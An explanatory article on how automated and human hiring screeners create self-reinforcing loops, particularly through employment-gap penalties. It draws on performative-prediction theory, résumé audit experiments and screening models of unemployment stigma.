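# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in automated hiring and similar screening

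## What is a self-reinforcing loop in screening?

A self-reinforcing loop in screening occurs when a decision about a person changes the records used in later decisions, in a way that seems to confirm the first decision. For example, an employer rejects an applicant, and the record of that rejection makes the next one more likely. Recruiters could create such loops with paper files long before screening was automated. Software adds scale, consistency and retraining, in which a model is refitted on recent cases, including some that the model itself has shaped.

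Suppose Petra, a bookkeeper, has been out of work for two months when she applies to a wholesaler. The wholesaler's software estimates a 0.46 probability that she would do well in the job. The wholesaler interviews nobody below 0.50, so she gets no interview. Four months later, still without work, she applies to a haulage firm, whose software treats long spells without a job as a bad sign and gives her 0.39. Her bookkeeping is as good as before. If one interview in five ends in an offer, the wholesaler's low score took away a one-in-five chance of avoiding the long gap that the haulage firm's software counted against her.

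This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. A *screener* is a person, rule or model that decides which applicants go on to the next stage. A *score* is a screener's numerical prediction of an applicant's success, and the *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes, here 0.50. A *callback* is an employer's positive reply to an application, usually an invitation to interview. An *employment gap* is a period without a job that is visible on the résumé. A model's *features* are the facts it takes as input, and a *label* is the recorded outcome from which it learns.

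What the model learns depends on the choice of label. If the wholesaler's labels are managers' ratings after a year in the job, the model learns, imperfectly, who does the work well. If the labels are past callbacks, it learns whom recruiters liked, and Petra's rejection can go into the next training set as an example of someone to reject.

### Three routes into later data

A decision can change the person's features, it can determine whose outcome anyone records, or it can change the outcome itself.

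In Petra's case, the loop works through her features. The wholesaler's refusal lengthened her employment gap, which went into her next score. This can happen without any retraining, since a fixed rule that took off points for every month without work would have the same effect. The loop requires that the earlier refusal lengthened the gap and that the later employer sees it and holds it against her. The evidence on this kind of loop comes from hiring itself, mainly from field experiments in which researchers send employers invented applications with gaps of different lengths.

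The loop can also run through recorded outcomes, without changing Petra's résumé. The wholesaler has ratings only for people it hired, so it never finds out how she would have done. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that exist only for the people a screener accepted. If the model underrates people with gaps, the data lack the cases that would correct the error, and retraining on the remaining cases can leave it in place. Evidence on this point has to come from settings where someone accepted people the model would have refused.

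In the outcome route, the decision helps cause the event that the score was meant to predict. For example, a bank refuses a loan to a small firm it judges likely to fail, and the firm fails for lack of money. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses a milder example, in which the bank grants the loan but charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The milder version is in one way more insidious, because the default enters the bank's own repayment records, whereas a refused borrower leaves no repayment record there. In hiring, this route has little scope when the label is job performance, because a rejected applicant has no performance in the job for the decision to affect. It has much more scope when the prediction concerns unemployment itself, as when an agency estimates who will still be out of work in a year. Most of the evidence therefore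 comes from credit, health care and services for job seekers.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer classification. It describes an automated decision as a chain. A person from the population has real attributes, which produce measurable features and, later, an outcome. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a threshold rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect any part of the chain except the computation of the prediction, which gives five loops. The paper checks this scheme against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and finds that it covers them. Its examples come mostly from lending, college admissions and recommendation systems. Only the ML model loop has a hiring example in the paper, and the other entries in the right-hand column are adaptations.

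| Loop | What the decision changes | A version in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | People from a group with few callbacks stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | Skills fade during months without practice |
| Feature | The measured traits | The gap on the résumé grows |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The firm learns only about people it hired |
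| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A job seeker refused a training place stays unemployed |

Selective labels correspond to the ML model loop. The sampling loop is similar, since in both the data come to leave out part of the population. The route through features includes both the individual loop, which changes the person, and the feature loop, which changes only what is recorded about them. If Petra's skills have faded, the haulage firm's lower score is accurate, and any injustice lies in how she came to be in that position. If only her résumé has changed, the lower score is a measurement error. An employer could reduce that error by ignoring the gap or testing her directly, but neither step would restore a lost skill.

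According to Pagan and colleagues, the outcome route forms a loop only if someone uses the altered outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. A refusal that ruins a firm is harmful, but it isn't self-reinforcing if no dataset keeps a record of it.

Some loops correct errors rather than making them worse. The same authors simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and new users tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 members to 89. In another run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and the feedback removed the error because each round brought accurate new information about what people wanted to watch. These are toy models with assumptions chosen to isolate one loop at a time. Hiring differs from the second run because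 a rejection gives the employer no new information about how well the applicant can work.

The term "self-reinforcing" avoids the confusion over "positive" and "negative" loops. Engineers call a loop positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it damps one, while other writers use the same words for good and bad effects.

### Predictions that come true and predictions that defeat themselves

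The sociologist Robert Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). He described an imaginary bank that was sound but that depositors in 1932 came to believe was insolvent. They queued to withdraw their money, and within days the withdrawals broke the bank, making the false belief true. Anyone who had spread the rumour could then point to the result as proof, which is why Merton wrote of "a reign of error". By contrast, astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

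Merton's labour-market example is closer to screening. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Many Black workers, unemployed after the First World War and shut out of the unions, then had few options but to take jobs from employers whose workers were on strike. Merton argued that exclusion came first, since Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because he gave no figures and the unions that admitted Black members may have differed from the rest in other ways.

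Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned Merton's idea into a more precise test. Someone must believe something about a person and act on that belief, and the action must make it true. Had they believed otherwise, the outcome would have been different. At least some of those involved must also wrongly think that the belief merely followed the facts. The haulage firm makes this mistake if it treats Petra's gap as a plain fact about her.

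The test is easier to apply to software than to prejudice. Biggs suspects that white Americans' belief in Black intellectual inferiority was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case changing the belief would not have opened the schools. With an automatic threshold, the link between belief and act is clear. If Petra's score had been 0.51 instead of 0.46, she would have been invited to an interview, though the invitation might not have shortened her time out of work. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, separates predictions that change an outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. If Petra would have failed the wholesaler's interview anyway, her score only caused her to be refused one stage earlier.

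By this definition, selective labels do not produce a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the rejected applicant does not change to match the prediction. The prediction may stay wrong indefinitely, and the employer never sees the job performance that would show the error.

A prediction can also defeat itself by prompting someone to prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates self-reinforcing and self-defeating predictions with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model estimates the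 next patient's chance at 0%. In the second case, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how some American school districts produce this second effect on purpose, by estimating each student's chance of graduating and giving extra help to those with low chances.

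The direction of the loop depends on how people use a score, even if the calculation behind it is the same. A prediction that a job seeker will be unemployed in a year is more likely to come true if the agency reserves its training places for people with better prospects, and less likely if it gives her a place and the training works. Judged on accuracy alone, the model will therefore look better at an agency that withholds training than at one where the training works.

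Economic sociologists call this influence of prediction on reality *performativity*. The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I do" at a wedding, and the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. *Is Economics Performative?* (MacKenzie 2006) describes the claim that economics acts on the world as well as describing it. The standard example is the Black–Scholes model for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe a trader who found prices on the new Chicago options exchange in 1973 to be 30 to 40 per cent above the model's. After the model's creators convinced him that it was right, he asked for more money to sell with. MacKenzie and Bamford are cautious about how far such trading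 pulled the market towards the model. They also stress that using a model can undermine its own assumptions, and their main example is the crash of October 1987.

MacKenzie distinguished three degrees of the effect: people use a model, its use changes what they do, or the world comes to resemble the model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies these degrees to machine learning. Any working screener changes what people do, since that is its purpose, but a self-fulfilling screener also makes the world come to resemble its model.

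Economists had noticed the problem even earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast can still come true after publication, provided the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning as *performative prediction*, a prediction that influences the outcome or the data it is about, and developed a formal theory of retraining for it.

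### Old bias and changes from outside

A screener can be unfair without any loop. Suppose the wholesaler trained its model on twenty years of choices by managers who disliked gaps. The model would mark Petra down on its first day, before its own decisions had affected the data. A loop starts when the model's decisions begin to change what happens afterwards, and in practice inherited unfairness and loops often occur together. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes patients whose group received poor care in the past. An accurate model predicts poor results for them, and clinicians who take this to mean that treatment is futile then withhold treatment. The poor care in the old records predates the model, but the withheld treatment is a new harm caused by using it. Cleaning the old records would deal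 with the earlier bias but leave in place the rule of withholding treatment when the model predicts a poor result.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of an ageing population, which makes a hospital's patients older whether or not the hospital uses any software. Similarly, a recession can lengthen job applicants' employment gaps. If gaps lengthen in the year after a firm installs a screener, the firm learns very little about loops, because gaps may have lengthened everywhere and one employer's rejections would hardly change the average.

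The possibility that the prediction merely followed the facts is harder to rule out. Perhaps Petra is a mediocre bookkeeper. The wholesaler's model may have given her a low score because something in her application reflected this, and her gap may have grown because other employers noticed it too. Biggs points out that sequences of this kind are common, so an employer can reasonably assume one. Under either account, the files would show a low score, a long gap and then a lower score. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher needs applicants who differ only in the gap, or a rejection that happened by chance.

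## Do employers hold time out of work against applicants?

People who have been out of work for a long time find jobs more slowly than people who have just lost one. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) charted this in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, using US household survey data for 2008 to 2011. The chance of finding a job in a given month fell steeply over the first few months of unemployment and changed much less after a year.

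The pattern has two possible explanations. One is *duration dependence*, the effect of time spent unemployed on a person's chance of finding a job. The other is *dynamic selection*, in which people with better prospects find jobs first, so those still looking after a year are mostly people who would have struggled from the start. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs on the same day. Half have a 40% chance of finding work each month, half have a 10% chance, and these chances never change. The average chance in the first month is 25%. Six months later, about 2 people from the stronger half and 27 from the weaker half are still looking, so the average has dropped to about 12%.

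Economists tried for decades to separate the effect of time out of work from the effect of weaker work histories using survey data, and got conflicting answers. Kroft and colleagues explain that employers see more about applicants than researchers do. If people with long gaps also tend to have less impressive work histories, and a survey records those histories poorly, researchers will attribute both effects to the gap.

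### How a résumé audit works

In a résumé audit, researchers send invented applications to real vacancies, vary one trait at random and count the replies. The best-known example in economics is a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which applicants with Black-sounding names received about 33% fewer callbacks than applicants with white-sounding names. To study unemployment, researchers randomise the date the applicant's last job ended.

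The researchers assigned the length of each employment gap at random, so strong and weak résumés were equally likely to have a long one. They also wrote everything the employer read, so no hidden difference in the applications can explain the result. If callbacks fall as gaps lengthen, the longer gaps are causing the drop.

An invented bookkeeper has no real skills that could fade, so an audit isolates what employers infer from her employment dates. They might infer that her skills have faded, or that other firms had a good reason to turn her down. An audit does not show whether these inferences would be correct for a real applicant with the same gap.

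### Twelve thousand résumés in 100 American cities

Between August 2011 and July 2012, Kroft and colleagues sent 12,054 fictitious résumés to 3,040 vacancies in sales, customer service, and administrative or clerical work. The vacancies were posted on one online job board and covered the 100 largest metropolitan areas in the United States. The team first collected about 1,200 real résumés. Roughly three-quarters of the currently unemployed gave the month and year they last worked, and about 95% didn't explain the gap, so the fictitious résumés did the same.

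Nearly every vacancy got four résumés. Two only just met the requirements, and two had a couple of extra years of experience and, in most cases, a higher qualification. Just under a quarter of applicants still had a job. The rest had been out of work for 1 to 36 months, with each length equally likely. The average applicant was 27 years old and had five years of experience. The researchers counted a callback only if the employer explicitly asked for an interview, which happened for 4.7% of the résumés.

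The callback rate was roughly 7% for applicants one month out of work and about 4% for those eight months out, a fall of around 45%. The rate hardly changed for longer gaps. It was 3.2 percentage points lower for gaps of seven to twelve months than for gaps of six months or less, 3.0 points lower for gaps of one to two years, and 2.9 points lower for gaps of two to three years. These three differences are statistically indistinguishable, so three years out of work looked no worse to employers than nine months.

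Because of this shape, a feedback loop that works by lengthening the employment gap does most of its harm in the early months. Petra, the bookkeeper whose two applications were four months apart, was on the steep part of the curve, where each month of delay substantially lowers an applicant's chances. Someone who has been out of work for a year has already lost nearly all she will lose, so more rejections keep her chances low but barely reduce them further.

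Applicants who still had a job did about 2 percentage points worse than those who had just lost one. Kroft and colleagues found this surprising, since newspapers at the time were reporting that some firms refused to consider the unemployed. They suggest that employers may doubt how serious an employed applicant is, or may need someone who can start at once. Whatever the reason, these employers were reacting to how long applicants had been unemployed rather than to unemployment itself.

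Callback rates also fell more steeply with time out of work where labour was scarce, as one would expect if employers read less into a gap when many good people are unemployed. The team estimated that lengthening a gap from three months to eight lowered the callback rate by about 1.2 percentage points in a city with average unemployment. Where the unemployment rate was 2.5 points higher, the same change lowered it by only about 0.1 points.

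In the experiment, the estimated penalty was larger for women than for men and larger in sales than in customer service, but neither difference was statistically significant. For men alone, the researchers could not rule out a penalty of zero. They found the penalty mainly in construction, manufacturing, and wholesale and retail trade, and found no significant penalty in business and financial services.

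### Audits in other places and of other workers

An earlier and much smaller audit found the largest effect. Felix Oberholzer-Gee made 628 submissions to Swiss employers. Kroft and colleagues report that a person out of work for two and a half years was almost 50 percentage points less likely to get an interview than someone with a job. Shorter gaps did not have this effect, and callbacks were higher for applicants who had been unemployed for less than a year.

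The Swedish evidence comes from a far larger sample. Eriksson and Rooth (2014), in *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?*, found that employers ignored short current spells of unemployment and long spells in the past. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Employers Care About Potential Employees’ Long-term Unemployment Spells?* (2014) reports that the study covered 8,466 applications to 3,786 employers between March and November 2007. A penalty of about 20% appeared at nine months in low- and mid-skill jobs, but the length of the gap made essentially no difference in high-skill jobs. A year of work was enough to cancel the effect of a year of past unemployment.

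That last finding means a loop of this kind can last only until someone hires the applicant. If one employer hires Petra and she stays for a year, the next should no longer hold her earlier time out of work against her.

The sharpest disagreement with Kroft and colleagues comes from the United States. For *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications*, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016) sent 12,224 résumés to 4,594 administrative and clerical vacancies in eight cities between March 2012 and August 2014. All the applicants were women aged 35 to 58 with four-year college degrees, and they had been out of work for 0, 4, 12, 24 or 52 weeks. About 10.4% received a callback, and the length of the gap had no detectable effect on callbacks. The odds of a callback after 52 weeks were 0.99 times the odds for someone newly unemployed. A drop of around 15% in the callback rate is within the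 margin of error, but a drop of 45% is well outside it.

Other features of the résumé did affect callbacks in the same experiment, so these employers were not simply choosing at random. Applicants aged 55 to 58 had odds of a callback about 43% lower than those of the younger women. An interim job, such as supermarket cashier or restaurant server, cut the odds by about 27%. For these women, taking a low-skill interim job hurt their chances more than a blank year would have, contrary to the common advice that any work is better than a gap.

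Two more American audits differ in the same way. Rand Ghayad found that longer unemployment reduced callbacks for male graduates, while John Nunley and colleagues found no effect for graduates aged 25 and 26. The table adds effect sizes to a 2016 comparison by Farber and colleagues.

| Audit | Place and time | Applicants | Jobs | Gaps tested | Effect of longer gaps on callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
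| Oberholzer-Gee | Zurich, 1999 | Women, 25–29 | Administrative assistant | 6–30 months | Higher below 12 months, lower above 18 |
| Eriksson and Rooth | Sweden, 2007 | Men and women, about 20–30 | 13 occupations | Up to 9 months | About 20% lower at 9 months in low- and mid-skill jobs, none elsewhere |
| Kroft and colleagues | 100 US cities, 2011–12 | Men and women, 19–40 | Clerical, customer service, sales | 1–36 months | About 45% lower by 8 months, then flat |
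| Ghayad | 25 US cities, 2012 | Male graduates, 25–30 | Professional, sales, administrative support | 1–12 months | Lower |
| Nunley and colleagues | US, 2013 | Graduates, 25–26 | Marketing, sales, assistant manager | 3–12 months | None |
| Farber and colleagues | 8 US cities, 2012–14 | Female graduates, 35–58 | Administrative and clerical | Up to 12 months | None |

Nüß (2017), in *Duration Dependence as an Unemployment Stigma*, studied whether German employers hold time out of work against applicants. Some newer experiments look at what filled that time: Sheryll Namingit and colleagues (2021) studied gaps caused by illness, and Igor Asanov and Maria Mavlikeeva (2025) studied self-employment.

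### Why the audits disagree

Kroft and colleagues gave their data to Farber and colleagues, who used it to check one difference between the two experiments at a time. Farber's team had counted any reply as a callback, whereas Kroft's had required an invitation to interview. Counting any reply in Kroft's data raised the callback rate to about 12%, but the penalty remained. It also remained when they looked only at clerical jobs, and it was about the same size in the cities both teams had used. None of these differences explains Farber's null result.

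Age is a more promising candidate, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to matter. In the model that Farber and colleagues use, an employer estimates an applicant's quality by averaging all the signals on the résumé, and each signal counts in proportion to its precision, meaning how little random noise it contains. If *h* stands for precision, the weight on the gap is

*h*(gap) ÷ sum of *h* over all signals.

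A recent spell of unemployment should count less against an applicant with a long career. If it is one of four equally precise signals on a résumé, it gets a quarter of the weight. An older applicant's résumé might have ten such signals, and the spell would then get a tenth.

The evidence on age is patchy. In Kroft's data the penalty was by far the largest for applicants aged 19 to 22, at about half a percentage point per month. It was under 0.1 points at ages 23 to 26, then rose to about 0.2 at 27 to 30 and nearly 0.3 at 31 to 39. Almost nobody in that sample was over 33, so it can't show what happens at 45. The applicants in Nunley's audit were 25 and 26, had short work histories and faced no penalty. Age can't be the whole explanation, though it may well be part of it.

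Differences in skill do not explain the conflicting results either. Eriksson and Rooth found no penalty in high-skill jobs, and the audits by Farber's and Nunley's teams used graduates. But the penalty in Eriksson and Rooth's Swedish study depended on the skill level of the job, and the clerical jobs in Farber's audit were not high-skill. In Kroft's experiment, the penalty was almost exactly the same for applicants with and without a bachelor's degree.

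Farber and colleagues also considered whether timing explained the difference, since Kroft's fieldwork came earlier in the recovery from the 2008 recession, when employers could be choosier. But Kroft found a larger penalty in cities with low unemployment, where this explanation would predict a smaller one. Interim jobs can't explain the difference, because Farber's team assigned them independently of the gap and left them out of the first two rounds.

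The length of the gap reconciles several of the studies. In *Whom Do Employers Want?* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by a larger team, applicants with 52 weeks of unemployment got fewer callbacks than those with shorter spells. Among applicants with spells of 24 weeks or less, length still made no difference. These results fit those from Sweden, where the penalty began at nine months, and Zurich, where it began even later. They fit badly with Kroft's curve, where most of the fall in callbacks came within the period that employers in the other studies disregarded.

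The evidence for a penalty at around a year is fairly good, although Nunley's null result is the main exception. The evidence for a penalty in the first six months depends heavily on Kroft and colleagues, and to some extent on Ghayad. Petra's gap was two months at her first application and six at her second, and the experiments conflict on whether employers would have treated the two gaps differently. In 2016, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter described the audits as "isolated fragments of evidence" and warned against extrapolating from any one of them.

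### Real applicants in Sweden

Unlike invented applicants, real job seekers can phone the employer, explain a gap in an interview or become less selective after a few rejections. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (Cederlöf and Roman, 2025) follows real job seekers in Sweden, using 2.4 million monthly reports that they filed with the public employment service between 2014 and 2019. Each report listed the jobs a person had applied for and the interviews they had attended, with dates.

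In an observational study, Cederlöf and Roman compared each person's chance of an interview at different points in the same spell of unemployment, which removes the effect of any trait that stays fixed throughout the spell. Across all job seekers, the chance of an interview fell by about 6% a month during the first year. For the same person over time, it fell by only 0.76% to 0.87% a month. Dynamic selection, in which people with better chances of an interview tend to leave unemployment sooner, accounted for at least 86% of the overall decline.

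Compounded from the first month to the eighth, the Swedish within-person decline is about 5% or 6%, compared with 45% in Kroft's American audit. It is also well below the 20% decline that Eriksson and Rooth found at nine months in low- and mid-skill Swedish jobs, though the Swedish records cover all kinds of jobs, including those where their audit found no penalty.

Part of the gap between the countries may come from how selective employers are. Cederlöf and Roman put the chance of an interview at the start of a spell at about 22%, and note that the callback rate in the Swedish audit was very similar. The callback rate in Kroft's experiment was below 5%. Farber and colleagues found that employers who call back more applicants pay less attention to the differences between them. Another possibility is that real job seekers shift towards jobs that are easier to get as the months pass. Their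 interview rate would then hold up even though employers were treating them worse, and the comparison within a spell would understate the penalty for any given job.

The Swedish records support the audits on two points. The decline was about 50% greater where labour was scarce, as in Kroft's cities. It also varied with age and was about 2% a month for the youngest job seekers, 0.6% for the middle-aged and about 2.2% for those aged 59 and over. This pattern is better evidence for the age explanation than anything in the audits, because most of the women in Farber's experiment were at the ages where Swedish employers cared least about time out of work.

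Job seekers wrote these reports partly to keep their benefits, so Cederlöf and Roman cannot completely rule out that reporting habits changed over a spell of unemployment. In a similar Swiss project, Rafael Lalive and colleagues digitised the search diaries of 15,000 people, but about 40% of the applications had no recorded outcome, and the team called its analysis inconclusive.

### What a callback leaves out

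Audits measure callbacks, an early step in hiring, so they don't show how a gap affects job offers. An employer might overlook the gap on paper but raise it at the interview, or might worry about it on paper but disregard it after meeting the applicant. Audits also mostly cover office and sales jobs with young applicants. They include only advertised vacancies, so they don't show how a gap affects people who find work through friends or former colleagues.

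The results also don't show whether a person or a program rejected a résumé. To check whether human readers notice gaps, Kroft and colleagues gave business students two résumés to assess and then asked what they remembered. The students recalled the length of unemployment about as accurately as they recalled education or experience. But the researchers never learned who or what had read the 12,054 résumés they sent to firms. Their university's ethics board barred them from contacting the firms and required them to delete the replies and keep no identifying information about an employer beyond its industry.

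Farber and colleagues noted in 2016 that mechanised first-stage screening had become common. They suggested it might explain the penalty for interim jobs, since a program could mark down experience that didn't match the vacancy, but they couldn't test this. All six audits in the table took place between 1999 and 2014, before any employer could have used a large language model to read applications. Callback rates would be the same whether a recruiter or a filter rejected everyone with a gap of more than six months.

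## How does one employer's rejection become evidence for the next, and how much does it matter?

An employer who sees a long employment gap may suspect that other employers have already evaluated the applicant and rejected her. Economists have built screening models on this suspicion. In *Job Search, Stigma Effect, and Escape Rate from Unemployment*, Vishwanath (1989) assumed that the chance of an employer contact leading to an offer depends on how long the applicant has been out of work, and justified the assumption by what the gap signals. Under fairly general conditions, job seekers in the model accept lower pay as time passes, but their rate of leaving unemployment still falls.

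In *Information Externalities in the Labour Market and the Duration of Unemployment*, Lockwood (1991) derived the stigma of long unemployment from how employers hire. Firms in this model give applicants an imperfect test before hiring them. Able people pass more often and find work sooner, so those still looking are less able on average. Any firm that gains from testing therefore also gains from hiring only people who have been out of work for less than a set time.

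Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers have just lost their jobs and half of them are able. An able bookkeeper passes an employer's test half the time, and the others pass one time in five. Anyone who passes gets a job. After one test each, 250 able people and 400 others are still looking, so the chance that a rejected applicant is able has fallen from 50% to 38%. A second test leaves 125 able people and 320 others. The chance is then 28%, and after a third test it is 20%.

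The same calculation is simpler in odds. An able person fails with probability 0.5 and anyone else with probability 0.8, so each failed test multiplies the odds that the applicant is able by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. Starting from even odds, the chance that she is able after *n* failed tests is

0.625ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.625ⁿ).

Nobody's ability changes in this example. About 63 of the 500 able bookkeepers fail all three tests by bad luck, and an employer who knows only that they failed will give each of them a one-in-five chance of being able. That estimate is correct for the whole group that failed all three tests, but too low for these 63.

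### Counting one test twice

Now suppose the second employer sees the gap and rejects the applicant without testing her. It rejects able people and others alike, so the group still contains 250 able people and 400 others, and the chance that she is able stays at 38%. A third employer sees a longer gap, assumes that two employers have tested her, and infers a chance of 28%.

This double counting drives the loop. The second employer rejected her because of the first test, and the third counts that rejection as a new test result. If later employers do the same, the inferred chance keeps falling even though nobody has learned anything new about her.

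| Rejections so far | Tests she has taken | Correct chance that she is able | Chance inferred by counting each rejection as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 28% |
| 3 | 1 | 38% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 38% | 13% |

The error can change whether she is tested. Suppose the third employer tests anyone with at least a 30% chance of being able. Using the correct figure, it would test her, and if she is able she would have an even chance of getting the job. Using 28%, it rejects her without a test, and her gap is longer when she applies to the fourth employer.

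An employer can learn something new from an earlier rejection only if whoever made it had information the employer lacks, such as the results of an interview or a work test. The wholesaler judged Petra only on her application, which the haulage firm also had. If the haulage firm reads the extra four months on her résumé as a sign that someone assessed her and found her unsuitable, it gives the wholesaler's refusal too much weight. But other employers may have interviewed her during those months, and their rejections would be real evidence.

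Careful employers would discount a long gap, because they would know roughly how often firms test people and how often they reject on the gap alone. But careful reasoning can still leave an able person stuck. If every employer wants at least a 40% chance that an applicant is able, nobody will test a person who has failed once, because the correct figure for that group is 38%. Without new tests the figure will stay there, and the group's 250 able people will never get the chance to show that they are able.

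Kroft and colleagues point out that screening models closely resemble models of *rational herding*, in which people choose one after another, seeing earlier choices but not the private information behind them. A person in such a model can sensibly copy the others even when their own information points the other way. Once people start copying, further choices add no information. Oberholzer-Gee's report on the Zurich audit makes the same connection in its title, *Nonemployment stigma as rational herding*. Hiring differs from standard herding in that the process ends when somebody hires the applicant. Employers also see less than the people in a herding model, because a résumé shows the length of a gap but not who refused the applicant or in what order. Even a careful employer has to guess how many tests an applicant failed during a six-month gap, which could be six or none.

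No audit has shown how common double counting is, because employers who infer that there were two tests respond the same way whether or not they are right.

Testing also harms other firms. In an earlier working paper, *Informational Externalities in the Labour Market*, Lockwood notes that testing lowers the average productivity of the people left unemployed, because the firms that test hire a larger share of the able ones. No single firm has a reason to take this into account, so in the 1991 model firms test too much and set too short a limit on time out of work, compared with what would be best for the economy as a whole.

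### Why a gap says less when jobs are scarce

A gap in a résumé is evidence against an applicant because they probably failed employers' tests during it, but they would have taken fewer tests if employers were hardly hiring. Suppose an unemployed bookkeeper has a 50% chance of a test each month in a boom and a 10% chance in a slump. With the same pass rates as before, about 89 able people and 266 others are still looking after six months of the boom, so 25% of them are able. After six months of the slump, about 368 able people and 443 others are still looking, so 45% are able. A six-month gap should therefore count heavily against an applicant in the boom and hardly at all in the slump.

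Two other explanations for the gap penalty make different predictions. The first is that people lose skills while out of work. If skills fade at the same pace in strong and weak job markets, the penalty should be the same in both. The second is that firms rank applicants and prefer the one with the shortest gap, as in a 1994 model by Olivier Blanchard and Peter Diamond. Ranking predicts a larger penalty in a slump, because an applicant with a long gap then competes with more people who have shorter gaps.

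The screening model therefore best fits Kroft and colleagues' finding that the penalty was larger where labour was scarce. They found this pattern whether they measured local conditions by the unemployment rate, its rise since 2008, or the number of vacancies per unemployed person. When they estimated the penalty city by city, it was steeper in cities where employers called back more of the newly unemployed, with a correlation of −0.78. The advantage of a better-qualified résumé did not detectably vary between cities, which suggests that weak job markets don't shrink every difference between applicants.

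On two of the three measures, callback rates in strong and weak markets converged after eight to ten months of unemployment. A better local job market therefore seems to help the newly unemployed most and may do little for people who have been out of work for a year.

Skill loss could still contribute to these results. Kroft and colleagues conclude only that skill loss at a steady, uniform rate can't easily explain them. Their screening prediction holds only if the same mix of people lose their jobs in good times and bad. The explanations might also overlap, for instance if employers rank applicants by the length of their gaps because they believe longer gaps mean weaker applicants.

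### Selection and duration dependence feed each other

Researchers usually ask how much of the fall in job-finding rates over a spell of unemployment comes from dynamic selection and how much from duration dependence. In a screening model, the first causes the second. Able people find work first, which is selection. Employers notice that the remaining people are weaker on average and become reluctant to interview anyone with a long gap. This lowers each remaining person's chances of finding work, which is duration dependence. Without selection, these employers would have no reason to avoid people with long gaps. Kroft and colleagues therefore doubt that separating the two is always meaningful.

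In 2012 the US Congressional Budget Office described a "self-perpetuating cycle" in which long unemployment makes employers less willing to hire, which prolongs unemployment. To measure the harm this reluctance does, we can ask how much longer people stay unemployed than they would if employers ignored employment gaps and everything else stayed the same. The answer depends on how many of the interviews lost to a gap would have led to a job.

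### Most lost interviews may not be lost jobs

Jarosch and Pilossoph (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, argue that few of them would have. In their model, workers differ in ability and firms differ in the minimum ability they need. A firm that receives a résumé sees only how long the applicant has been unemployed. It can then pay for an interview, which reveals her ability exactly. The firm interviews her if

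chance that she is qualified × value of filling the job ≥ cost of the interview.

Jarosch and Pilossoph set the cost of an interview at 10% of a month's output and the value of a filled job at about 65%. A firm therefore breaks even on an interview when the applicant has about a 15% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.65) of being qualified. It refuses to interview people with long gaps only when at least about 85% of them would have failed anyway, so for most of them the gap only means being rejected before the interview instead of after it.

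They fitted the model to American job-finding rates for 2011 and 2012 and to the callback curve from Kroft's audit. It also roughly reproduced the weaker penalty in cities with high unemployment, which they had not used in the fitting. They then made interviews free in the model, so that every firm interviewed everyone. People out of work for six months or more got over twice as many interviews, but their monthly chance of finding a job rose only from 25.3% to 26.0%. The share of the population in long-term unemployment fell by less than 8%.

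The effect is small on average but large for a few people. At six months, removing the gap penalty raised the job-finding rate of the most able workers by 92%, and that of workers qualified for 70% of vacancies by 35%. The least able gained nothing, because the firms that had refused to interview them would not have hired them anyway. The average is small because most of the long-term unemployed in the model belong to this last group. If Petra is a good bookkeeper, the average is a poor guide to her own losses.

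Jarosch and Pilossoph also tried a version in which skills fade during unemployment and firms rank competing applicants by their employment gaps. In this version, an employer may pass over someone it would interview if she were the only applicant. Removing the gap penalty raised job finding by 7% to 8% among people out of work for three months or more, and cut long-term unemployment from 0.83% of the population to 0.68%. The newly unemployed did slightly worse, because the ranking had favored them. These effects are larger than in the earlier version but still far smaller than the change in interviews.

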